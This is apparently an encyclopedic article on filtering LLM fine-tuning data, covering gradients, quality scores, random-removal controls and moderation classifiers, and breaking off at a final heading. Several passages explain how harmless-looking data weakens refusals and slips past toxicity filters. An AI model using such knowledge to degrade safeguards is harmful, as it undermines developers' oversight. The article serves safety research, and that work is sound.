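# Filtering fine-tuning data to keep out harmful and low-quality examples, and where filtering fails

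## How a filter changes what a model learns

Data filtering means removing unwanted examples from a training set before a model learns from it. Developers of large language models filter fine-tuning data, among other kinds. Fine-tuning is the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant or fits it to a particular job.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller set of examples. In the usual form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. These pairs may come from paid writers, public forums,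 other language models, or customers who upload their own data to a company's fine-tuning service, and some contain responses the model shouldn't imitate.

A filter scores each example and deletes those whose scores fall beyond a threshold, and the model is trained on the rest. Developers hope this keeps the model from learning what the bad examples would have taught it. How well this works depends on what a single example contributes to training and on whether deleting it removes only that contribution.

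### From an example to a change in the weights

The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter illustrates the purpose of the stage with the question "What is the capital of France?" A model fresh from pretraining might continue with more questions about capitals, because that extends the pattern. After fine-tuning it answers that the capital is Paris. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, has the same form at both stages. The data differ, and so does the choice of tokens that count. Developers usually mask the prompt: the model still reads it, but only the tokens of the response enter the loss. Sebastian Raschka gives the loss on one example, in slightly different notation, as

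$$\ell(\theta; z_i) = -\frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{t \in R_i} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is all the model's weights, $z_i$ is the example, $R_i$ is the set of positions of its response tokens, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the token at position $t$ given all the tokens before it. The loss is zero when every response token has a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities shrink. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, sum the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, which gives long responses more influence.

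The gradient of an example, $g_i = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; z_i)$, is a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss on that example rises as that weight increases, so moving all the weights slightly against the gradient lowers the loss. Xie and colleagues write the gradient at the model's output as the model's probability for each possible next token minus a target, which is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others. Suppose the token in the example is "Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.3. Their entries are −0.4 and +0.3, so a step against the gradient raises the score of "Paris" and lowers that of "Lyon". If the model had already given "Paris" 0.99, the entry would be −0.01 and the example would barely change the weights, so what a model learns from an example depends on the model as well as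 the text.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Much of the research on filtering instead uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes less computing power. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the formula as $W' = W + \gamma BA$. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, $\gamma$ is a constant, and training adjusts only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the inner dimension of the product) of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An example's gradient then has entries only for $B$ and $A$. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but for supervised training it compared only losses and did not test behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests.

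### What deletion does to the update

Training takes the examples in small batches and changes the weights after each batch. With an example weight $w_i$ attached to each example, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} w_i\, g_i$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, use this rule with example weights anywhere between 0 and 1. Ordinary fine-tuning sets them all to 1. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, describe a whole dataset as a vector of such weights, in which setting $w_i = 0$ amounts to removing example $i$. A filter, on this description, is a vector of zeros and ones. (Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales the summed gradient before taking the step. The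 example weights still multiply whole gradients inside the sum.)

This restriction matters whenever one example teaches something good and something bad together. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort support tickets, and one example reads "My refund is late and I cannot pay my rent", with the label "urgent". The label is right. But if nearly every ticket in the dataset with the word "refund" in it is urgent, a step on this example may strengthen two links at once, one from the customer's predicament to the label and one from the bare word "refund" to the label. The word is a shortcut: a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Call the useful part of the gradient $u$ and the shortcut-promoting part $v$. The developers would like to keep $u$ and lose $v$, and the example weight gives them

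$$w\,(u + v) = w\,u + w\,v$$

The weight $w$ scales both parts of the ticket's gradient together. Setting it to 1 keeps both, 0 removes both, and a value in between, such as 0.5, shrinks both without changing their proportion. Cao and colleagues criticize reweighting in general because it reduces the size of a harmful gradient without correcting its direction. Deleting the ticket also doesn't remove the shortcut from the update if a few hundred other tickets supply the same $v$.

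Deleting an example also changes the model indirectly, by changing the gradients of the examples that remain. Gradients depend on the model's current parameters, which follow a different path during training once the example is gone. Chen and colleagues treat the finished model as a function of the weights given to all the training examples. A filter gives a weight of zero to each example it removes and one to each example it keeps. Its effect on a measurement, such as the loss on a test question, is the result with those weights minus the result with every weight set to one. Some methods estimate this difference, but observing it requires training the model both with and without the filter.

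Two recent methods make filtering slightly less all-or-nothing. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) describes a filter that gives noisy tokens in a response the same "ignore" label that masks the prompt. Because an example's gradient is a sum over its tokens, this filter can keep part of the gradient, though it still keeps or drops each token's contribution whole. *TailSFT* (2026) changes the choice of examples during training. At each step, the algorithm drops a fraction of the examples that the model already fits, judging by how far the loss on each has fallen since the start. Each example's weight is still 0 or 1, but it can be 1 early in training and 0 later.

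### Four kinds of bad example

Developers delete examples for quite different reasons. The table gives an invented case of each.

| Kind of example | Invented case | Reason to delete it | Visible in its text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality | "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" with the answer "Water boil at 50 degree" | The model learns errors and bad writing | Yes, to a reader who knows the subject |
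| Openly harmful | A request for a way into a colleague's email, with working instructions | The model learns to comply with such requests | Yes |
| Safety-degrading | "Give me three ways to save water at home", with a neat bulleted list | Training on it makes the model likelier to comply with harmful requests | No |
| Shortcut-promoting | The refund ticket with the correct label "urgent" | The model learns to go by the word "refund" | Not in the example alone |

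Openly harmful text is easier to filter out than harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity-detection tools can screen out the former, but the latter can evade them entirely. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds explicitly and implicitly harmful data in *GradShield*, a study of filtering for fine-tuning services.

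Training on a harmless example, such as a list of water-saving tips, can make a model less safe because all examples act on the same weights, so a step on one text changes the probability of every other text. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, show that for a single small step the size of this side effect depends on how closely the gradients of the two texts align. An example that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a helpful list might make it more likely to do so after a dangerous question as well. This explanation is plausible but not established. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects several proposed explanations of which harmless examples cause the damage: resemblance to harmful examples, being an outlier in the dataset, similarity between the fine-tuning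 data and the data that first made the model safe, and a style of general instruction rather than a narrow task. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, noticed that the examples their method picked out as damaging were often lists, bullet points or maths questions. Plenty of good training data looks like that, so format alone is a poor reason to delete an example.

Examples that promote shortcuts escape inspection for another reason. They are often correctly labelled, as Cao and colleagues point out, so a filter that looks for wrong labels lets them through. A careful reader would find nothing wrong with the refund ticket, because the problem is a correlation across the dataset. Someone could find it by counting how often "refund" appears with each label, but only if they thought to check that word.

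### Score, threshold and retraining

Every filter starts by scoring each example. The score can come from a simple rule, such as a minimum response length, or from a classifier trained to recognise toxic text. It can also come from an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade each example against a written rubric, or from the example's gradient, which is used to estimate how training on the example would change the model. The first three methods assess the text itself, so only gradient-based scores directly measure the model's response to it, which is what matters for safety-degrading examples.

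The threshold $\tau$ then turns scores into example weights. If $s_i$ is the score of example $i$ and high scores are bad, the filter sets $w_i = 0$ when $s_i > \tau$ and $w_i = 1$ otherwise. Developers can choose $\tau$ directly, or they can choose what share of the data to delete, such as the worst-scoring tenth, which determines $\tau$. Even a score that ranks the examples perfectly is of little use if $\tau$ is so high that enough bad examples remain to do damage, or so low that the model loses material it needed.

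The last step is retraining, which must start from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Training the damaged model further on the cleaned data would be a different procedure, because the bad examples have already changed its weights. In GradShield, for instance, Hu and colleagues first fine-tune on the complete dataset and test the resulting model for safety. They score the examples only if the model fails, then delete some and fine-tune again from the original weights.

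### Measuring whether a filter works

Some measures assess how well a filter sorts examples, and others assess the model trained on the filtered data. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, of which 100 are bad, and a filter deletes 90 of the bad ones and 4,995 good ones. Its recall, or true-positive rate, is the share of bad examples it deletes, which is 90 per cent. Its false-positive rate is the share of good examples it deletes, which is 5 per cent. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the deleted examples were bad, even though both rates look respectable. Recall also needs to be compared with the share of the dataset deleted, because deleting half the dataset at random would remove about half of the bad examples.

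Recall and the false-positive rate both change with the threshold. To evaluate the score independently of any one threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the ROC-AUC. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. An uninformative score has an area of 0.5, and a perfect score has an area of 1.

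Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which examples are bad. Researchers often arrange this by mixing a known bad dataset into a clean one. Data from ordinary sources has no such labels, and for examples that degrade safety, even the correct label is unclear because the damage depends on the model and the rest of the data. In these cases, researchers have to judge the filter by testing the model trained on the filtered data.

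Papers usually measure the finished model's safety by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. A lower ASR is safer. Papers differ in how they decide what counts as compliance. Hu and colleagues search each response for phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I cannot", "unable to" and "do not", and count any response without one as a success for the attacker. This method is easy to run but crude, because it counts a rambling, useless answer as compliance and a set of dangerous instructions that happens to include "do not" as a refusal. He and colleagues also report a keyword-based figure, but their main ASR comes from a language model that rates each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a success. ASRs from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

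ASR may drop after filtering partly because the model trains on fewer examples, whichever ones the filter removes. Deleting any 5,085 examples from the dataset above shortens one pass of training by about 100 steps out of 2,000, with batches of 50. This may slightly weaken everything the model learns from the data, good or bad. A random-removal control measures this effect by training a model in the same way after deleting the same number of examples at random. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compare every filter they test with such a control. If ASR is 40 per cent after training on everything, 27 per cent after random removal and 25 per cent after filtering, the choice of examples accounts for only 2 points of the 15-point drop. Confirming so small a difference would take several random draws and several training runs.

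## Removing low-quality examples by rules and quality scores

Low-quality examples should be the easiest kind to filter out, because a reader who knows the subject can see what is wrong with them. Nobody can read a million examples, so developers use scores that approximate such a reader's judgment. The scores that take the least compute count words, while those that take the most call a large language model for every example.

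Most research on these scores is called data selection. Researchers in this area often keep only the best 5 per cent of a dataset, whereas a developer cleaning a dataset might delete just the worst 5 per cent. Most of the evidence concerns the harsher procedure, so it is a poor guide to light cleaning.

### Rules and perplexity

Rules filter examples using only their text, for instance by deleting responses shorter than ten words, responses in the wrong language, responses with unclosed code blocks, or exact copies of other examples. These rules take almost no compute, but they can remove much of a dataset. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several filters separately to Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. Keeping only pages that a small classifier recognised as English left 28.2 per cent of the text. A limit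 on repeated lines and phrases left 45.3 per cent, and a requirement that common English words such as "the" or "of" occur at least twice left 50.4 per cent. Requiring common words is reasonable for web pages but not for fine-tuning data, where many good responses are short. The rule would delete the correct answer "Water boils at 100 °C" along with "Water boil at 50 degree".

Removing duplicates is safer, but some duplicates are deliberate. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed exact duplicates from the sources of Tülu 2, an open fine-tuning dataset. This cut the dataset's 140 "hardcoded" examples to 14, which suggests that the developers had included each one ten times to make the model learn it.

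Length is a popular criterion because long responses tend to be detailed. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested it in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*. From 2 million fine-tuning examples, they kept the 3.5 per cent with the longest responses. A model trained on these examples averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, while one trained on a random 3.5 per cent averaged 82.6. Most of the gap came from BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, where the score was 57.7 instead of 78.4.

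Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, so a perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Computing it takes one pass of the model over each example and no training. High perplexity may be a sign of garbled text, but also of a rare name, a surprising fact or a language the model handles poorly. Low perplexity may come from boilerplate or from clean arithmetic. Some researchers therefore keep the middle of the range, while others keep the highest-perplexity examples because they think hard examples teach the model more. *SPICE* (2026), which includes selecting the highest-perplexity tenth of examples as one of its baselines, repeats an earlier warning that perplexity does not directly measure difficulty or quality.

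### Instruction-following difficulty

A response can have high perplexity simply because its subject is unusual. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) corrects for this by comparing the model's perplexity on the response with and without the instruction. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, give the formula as

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the response and PPL is perplexity. A score of 1 or more means that the instruction did not help the model to predict the response, which may be a sign that the two don't belong together. The usual procedure deletes those examples and then keeps the highest-scoring part of the remainder, on the view that these examples are hard but learnable.

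Suppose three responses each have an average loss of 2.0 without their instructions, which is a perplexity of 7.39. With the instructions, the losses are 1.2, 1.9 and 2.1, and the perplexities are 3.32, 6.69 and 8.17. Dividing these by 7.39 gives IFD scores of 0.45, 0.90 and 1.11. The filter deletes the response that scored 1.11. If it keeps only one of the other two, it keeps the one that scored 0.90 and deletes the one that scored 0.45, which is the response its instruction made most predictable. Short factual answers score lowest. "Paris" is very improbable on its own and almost certain after a question about the capital of France, so its IFD is close to 0.

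*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the method with a model that has had a little prior training on the data. The model scores every example, and the filter drops those that score 1 or more and keeps the top tenth, about 1.75 million examples. This version divides the average losses instead of the perplexities. The two formulas agree on which examples score above 1, but they can rank the others differently. For example, a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.2 scores lower than a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 by perplexity (0.45 against 0.78) but higher by loss (0.60 against 0.50).

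Fu and colleagues point out a weakness that is easiest to see when the formula is rewritten token by token:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of response tokens, and $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the instruction raises the log-probability of token $t$. If every $\Delta_t$ were 0.01, the score would be 0.99, near the top of the accepted range, even though the instruction made almost no difference to any token. Such tokens are common. In Alpaca-GPT-4, a set of 52,000 examples, the instruction changed the log-probability of about 22 per cent of response tokens by 0.01 or less, as measured with the small model GPT-2. For instance, the model predicts "Einstein" after "Albert" in a text about a famous scientist, whatever the instruction was.

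The score can also depend on superficial wording. One example in the dataset asks for the average of four numbers, and when Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean", its IFD dropped sharply. The example's meaning and quality were unchanged, but a filter with a threshold between the two scores would keep one version and delete the other. This single example doesn't show how often the problem occurs. To make the score less sensitive to wording, they score only the tokens that the instruction affects most, add small random noise to the model's numerical representation of the text, and prefer examples whose scores stay high and steady. Models trained on the 5 per cent of the data selected this way beat models trained on the full dataset by up to 5.48 points on average across eight benchmarks.

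### Ratings by language models

An LLM judge can assess qualities that perplexity misses, such as whether an answer is useful. Developers also use such judges, with different rubrics, to look for harmful content. The approach grew out of two results from 2023. LIMA fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hand-picked examples, and the model outperformed others trained on much more data. AlpaGasus then replaced the hand-picking with grades from ChatGPT. Both results made small, clean datasets seem the obvious choice for fine-tuning, but neither project tested selection from millions of mixed examples.

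In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the examples a rating filter would keep with those it would discard. They had GPT-4o-mini grade 300,932 examples from 0 to 5 for rarity, complexity and informativeness, then corrected grades that looked inconsistent with those of similar examples. They trained separate models on the examples graded 3 to 5, on those graded 0 to 2 (after removing code, tables and similar material), and on the full dataset. With Mistral-7B as the base model, the average scores were 50.3 for the high-rated examples, 45.7 for the low-rated ones and 48.7 for the full dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, they were 56.0, 51.8 and 56.8. Deleting the low-rated examples therefore raised Mistral's average by 1.6 points and lowered Llama's by 0.8.

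Neither difference means much, given the noise. Two Mistral runs on the full dataset, identical except for the random seed, had scores on the knowledge test MMLU with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, and most of the other results come from a single run. But the comparison suggests that the low-rated examples had some value. The Llama model scored 57.0 when trained on about 55,000 of them selected by response length, higher than when trained on the entire highly rated set, although Mistral scored only 42.7 with the same selection criterion. The rubric makes some mistakes likely. For example, a correct answer about the capital of France is neither rare nor complex, but a model still has to learn to answer such questions briefly.

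Grading every example with a commercial model is expensive, so DEITA, another selection method, uses two smaller scorers trained on ChatGPT's grades. One estimates the complexity of the instruction, and the other estimates the quality of the response. DEITA ranks examples by both scores and skips those that closely resemble examples it has already chosen. *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) found that the complexity scorer is strongly biased towards long text, so DEITA may discard a short but difficult question as easy.

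They also argue that a general quality score works poorly for maths and code, since one wrong step can spoil a well-written solution. Their system sorts examples into seven types and uses different scorers for them. For maths, it scores each step and takes the lowest score. For code, a language model reviews and corrects the program, and the score depends on how many lines it leaves unchanged. This code scorer judged correctness accurately only 70 per cent of the time on a test of 1,000 problems.

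### A test on millions of examples

Studies of these scores had typically selected about 10,000 examples from pools of 100,000 to 200,000. Ivison and colleagues asked whether the results would hold at the scale that developers of deployed models use. They collected all the available data from the sources of Tülu 2 and its successor, Tülu 3, which gave pools of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples. They then fine-tuned models on selections of up to 2.5 million examples and tested them on seven tasks: general knowledge, school maths, hard reasoning, multilingual questions, programming, reading comprehension and open-ended chat.

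The method that did best, RDS+, does not measure quality at all. It looks for training examples that resemble a small set of query examples from the tasks the model should learn. A language model reads each example and produces a hidden state, which is a long list of internal values, at every token. RDS+ averages the final layer's states, with more weight on later tokens because their states can reflect more of the preceding text:

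$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, and $e$ is the vector that represents the whole example. The algorithm compares these vectors by the angle between them. It then cycles through the query examples, adding the closest training example not yet chosen for each one, so that no single query dominates the selection.

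The table gives average scores over the seven tasks for models based on Llama 2 7B. In the columns for 10,000 examples, methods that use queries choose a separate dataset for each task. In the last column, every method produces one dataset for all seven.

| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal shares from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
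| Random from the whole pool | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Similarity by a separate embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Perplexity and IFD scored below random selection in every column. RDS+ also beat the dataset assembled by hand for Tülu 2, which scored 49.5. For selections larger than 326,000 from this pool, Ivison and colleagues tested only RDS+ and random selection, because of the computing power required. RDS+ stayed ahead at every size. With about 6 per cent of the pool it roughly equalled training on everything, and with more than a million examples it did better. Scoring millions of examples also takes computing power, and they estimated that it was worthwhile only for selections of roughly 326,000 or more.

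The comparison somewhat favors RDS+, which has examples of the target tasks to work from, while perplexity and IFD have none. To find out how much this mattered, Ivison and colleagues replaced the queries with prompts from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult chat requests. On the Tülu 2 pool, the score barely changed, at 50.4. On the Tülu 3 pool, with a newer base model, it fell from 76.1 to 67.3, well below the 74.7 of balanced random selection. RDS+ is therefore likely to help less when developers can't specify what the model will be used for.

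### Why small-pool results did not carry over

Selecting a fixed number of examples is much stricter when the pool is larger. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 keeps the top 5 per cent, but choosing 10,000 from 5.8 million keeps fewer than 2 in 1,000. If the score is partly wrong, the very top of the ranking will contain many examples that scored highly because of the error. This would explain why the results for perplexity and IFD got worse when the pool grew, while those for random selection hardly changed.

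The large pool was also far more mixed. About 71 per cent of it came from Open Orca, a collection of answers by GPT models, and another 23 per cent from FLAN, a collection of mostly conventional language-processing tasks. A mixed pool, unlike a small pool from one source, contains examples that differ widely in style, and style can affect a score more than quality does. Ivison and colleagues found that perplexity and IFD each selected heavily from particular sources. They use this to explain why IFD did well on AlpacaEval, the chat test, which rewards training on text from GPT models.

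IFD's ranking in that test also depended heavily on the evaluation. With 326,000 examples selected, IFD had the highest score on the chat evaluation AlpacaEval, 57.4 compared with 45.6 for RDS+. On the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, it scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for balanced random selection. SQuAD compares the model's words with a short reference answer, so some of the gap may come from correct but wordy answers.

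Selection by difficulty can fail on small pools as well. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five difficulty scores, including perplexity, on three datasets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. They attribute this to coverage, or how well the selected examples represent the whole dataset. To measure coverage, they grouped the examples by their hidden states and compared each group's share of the selection with its share of the full dataset. Random selections always matched the full dataset most closely, and selections that matched it poorly tended to give lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Some of that correlation may be due to size, since larger selections match the dataset better and provide more training.

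Pandia and colleagues then selected for coverage alone by taking one example from each cluster. This did about as well as random selection on the multiple-choice datasets, which random selection already covered. On the much more varied Tülu 3 mixture, it beat every other method they tried when the selection was small. Selecting by difficulty score therefore seems to fail partly because it picks examples from only a few regions of the data, whatever the size of the pool.

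### Recent studies that find gains

Other recent work reports clear gains from selection, though some of it, like Fu and colleagues' result, comes from small pools. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, selected a tenth of each of two datasets, which had 52,000 and about 70,000 examples. Their score measures how far an example, placed in the prompt as a demonstration, lowers the IFD of related examples. An LLM judge preferred the resulting models to models trained on the full datasets. However, their main tables have no random baseline, and beating the full dataset is limited evidence for the score, because a smaller dataset can do better even when its examples are chosen at random. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with Mistral, a random selection from the low-rated examples scored 48.3, while all of the low-rated examples scored 45.7.

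Han and Huang did include random selection in a further test on medical questions, where they kept 30 per cent of the data. With Llama-3.1-8B, their selection scored 46.0 on the exam questions of MedQA, compared with 29.5 for random selection and 44.2 for all the data. On the medical part of MMLU, it scored 65.3, compared with 45.7 for random selection and 71.3 for all the data. Selecting by their score therefore gave much better examples than selecting at random, but the deleted 70 per cent still contained data that helped on MMLU. They also checked whether high IFD identifies helpful demonstrations. The top tenth by IFD and the top tenth by effect on other examples shared only 10 to 14 per cent of their members, hardly more than by chance.

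Mirza and colleagues report the broadest gain. They selected 100,000 of 707,000 examples and trained five base models on them. On average over 13 benchmarks, this subset beat random selection, DEITA, selecting the longest responses, and the full dataset. The method combined quality and difficulty scores with quotas for different types of task, and chose the best example within each cluster. When the pool consisted almost entirely of two types of task, none of the methods beat random selection, so the method seems to need a pool varied enough for the quotas to help.

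At a larger scale, the advantage of RDS+ is less certain than the Tülu results suggest. Shu and colleagues compared it with random selection on 2 million examples, the real fine-tuning data of a released model, and averaged five runs for each result. RDS+ scored 82.60 and random selection 82.58. Training on all the data scored 83.25, so a random 3.5 per cent did nearly as well as the full dataset. Their own variant of RDS+, which rescales the hidden states so that a few dominant directions do not determine the similarities, scored 83.96. The gain is real but modest, and the variant, like RDS+, needs examples from the target tasks.

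The same dependence helps to explain why *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) beat random selection in most of its tests on a pool of about 37,000 examples. The researchers had 1,024 examples of the target data and measured success by the loss on more data of that kind. Their raw scores favoured short examples, so they divided the pool into ten groups by length and selected equally from each.

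Differences in experimental setup explain some of the apparent conflict between these findings. Quality and difficulty scores work best on small, uniform pools, especially when the filtered data is compared with the full dataset and a language model judges the answers. In experiments with large, mixed pools, a random baseline and varied tests, most of the successful methods either deliberately preserve variety or use examples of the target task.

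### Filtering too hard

Even when a quality score is useful, filtering too strictly by it can remove good examples. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance rose and then fell as the share of data kept increased. The best share was 50 per cent for one dataset and 80 per cent for another, so keeping only a small fraction would have lost useful material from both. Because no fixed percentage suits every dataset, developers have to find the threshold by retraining.

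In an older pretraining experiment, Gao (2021, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*) filtered Common Crawl with a classifier that scored pages by their resemblance to OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages with a reputation for quality. The mildest filter discarded 41 per cent of the documents and the harshest 93 per cent. As the filter became harsher, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then declined. A shortage of data can't have caused the decline, because Gao started with more raw data for the harsher filters so that every training set contained 40 gigabytes of text.

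Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A simple model makes the problem concrete. Suppose that a high score $s$ is good and that it is the sum of true quality $q$ and an independent error $e$, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an example with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

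where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the two are equal, an example that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better. Harsher filtering still raises average quality in this model, though by less than the scores suggest. For the trained model to get worse, the filter must also remove something else of value.

Gao found evidence of such a loss. The share of text resembling books stayed nearly constant until the filter discarded about 60 per cent of the documents, then fell steeply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Neither kind of text is bad, but neither looks much like OpenWebText2. Accuracy on tests related to books and medical research declined soon afterwards.

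Mohri and colleagues also studied pretraining, comparing unfiltered Common Crawl with five filtered versions, using samples small enough to train on repeatedly. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filters gave a lasting improvement. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss. Large models even gained from extra documents with their words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. They project that matching this result on all of Common Crawl would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Until training runs reach that scale, they expect filtering to remain important where computing power is limited.

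They make an exception for text that teaches the wrong answer in a familiar context. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will presumably learn it, however large the model is. They briefly checked Common Crawl and found that such statements are rare. But every fine-tuning example directly teaches the model what to say after a particular prompt, so a wrong response does this same kind of harm. The argument against filtering web pages therefore gives little support for leaving wrong answers in fine-tuning data. It better supports keeping correct responses that get low scores for being short, plain or unlike the rest.

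## Removing harmful content with classifiers and model judges

A reader can also spot openly harmful examples, such as the request for a way into a colleague's email answered with working instructions. To find them at scale, developers use moderation classifiers, which are models trained specifically to recognise harmful text, and LLM judges, whose rubric here is a policy on harm instead of a list of qualities. Companies designed both mainly to check live chatbot conversations, but training examples have the same form, so developers can use the tools unchanged.

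### Scoring a prompt and its response

Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that Meta made by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model to label conversations "safe" or "unsafe". For filtering, the probability of the label is more useful than the label itself, because it lets developers rank examples and choose a threshold. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, use this probability as the score:

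$$s(x, y) = p_\phi(\text{"unsafe"} \mid c, x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $c$ is the classifier's list of harm categories, and $\phi$ is the classifier's weights. The email example with working instructions might score 0.97, and the same request followed by a refusal might score 0.03. A filter that scored only prompts would delete both, even though the model should learn to refuse such requests. WildGuard, another classifier, handles this by separately labeling whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

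OpenAI's Moderation API rates text separately for each harm category. Pan and colleagues take the highest of these ratings as the overall score, so a text with 0.1 for violence and 0.6 for harassment scores 0.6. Harmful text that fits none of the categories gets a low score.

Classifiers can be small enough to run on millions of examples. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with others with 7 to 27 billion. Its training examples came from WildGuard's training set, and GPT-4.1 supplied the harm categories for the unsafe ones, so it may have learned mistakes from both.

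An LLM judge needs no special training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-4 with a list of prohibited uses, the request, the response and a rubric, and GPT-4 returned a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. Developers can make a judge look for a new kind of harm by editing that list, whereas a classifier may need new training data.

### Harm categories and providers' checks

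Companies' moderation categories are fairly narrow. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* lists hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and prompt injection. A polite phishing email or code with a deliberate security hole may not fall under any of these. Usage policies are broader. Qi and colleagues drew on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies for a test set with 11 categories, including malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning.

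Companies that sell fine-tuning screen their customers' data for harmful content. According to its documentation as of March 2025, Microsoft automatically checks training data when a customer imports it. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity level, the whole training job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories, such as hate and fairness, self-harm, or violence. The customer must then find and fix the offending examples. Microsoft also tests the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before making it available for deployment. This second check can catch harmful behavior learned from examples that looked harmless, if the test prompts elicit it.

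Qi and colleagues note that OpenAI was already screening fine-tuning data in 2023. That screening may since have become stricter than OpenAI's public moderation tool. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a forum thread from August 2025, a customer reported that the public tool had approved almost all of a dataset that the fine-tuning service then rejected as unsafe. Another customer described the same problem, but two complaints are little evidence of how the check works. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide states that the fine-tuning platform is now being wound down and no longer accepts new users.

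### How much openly harmful data the tools catch

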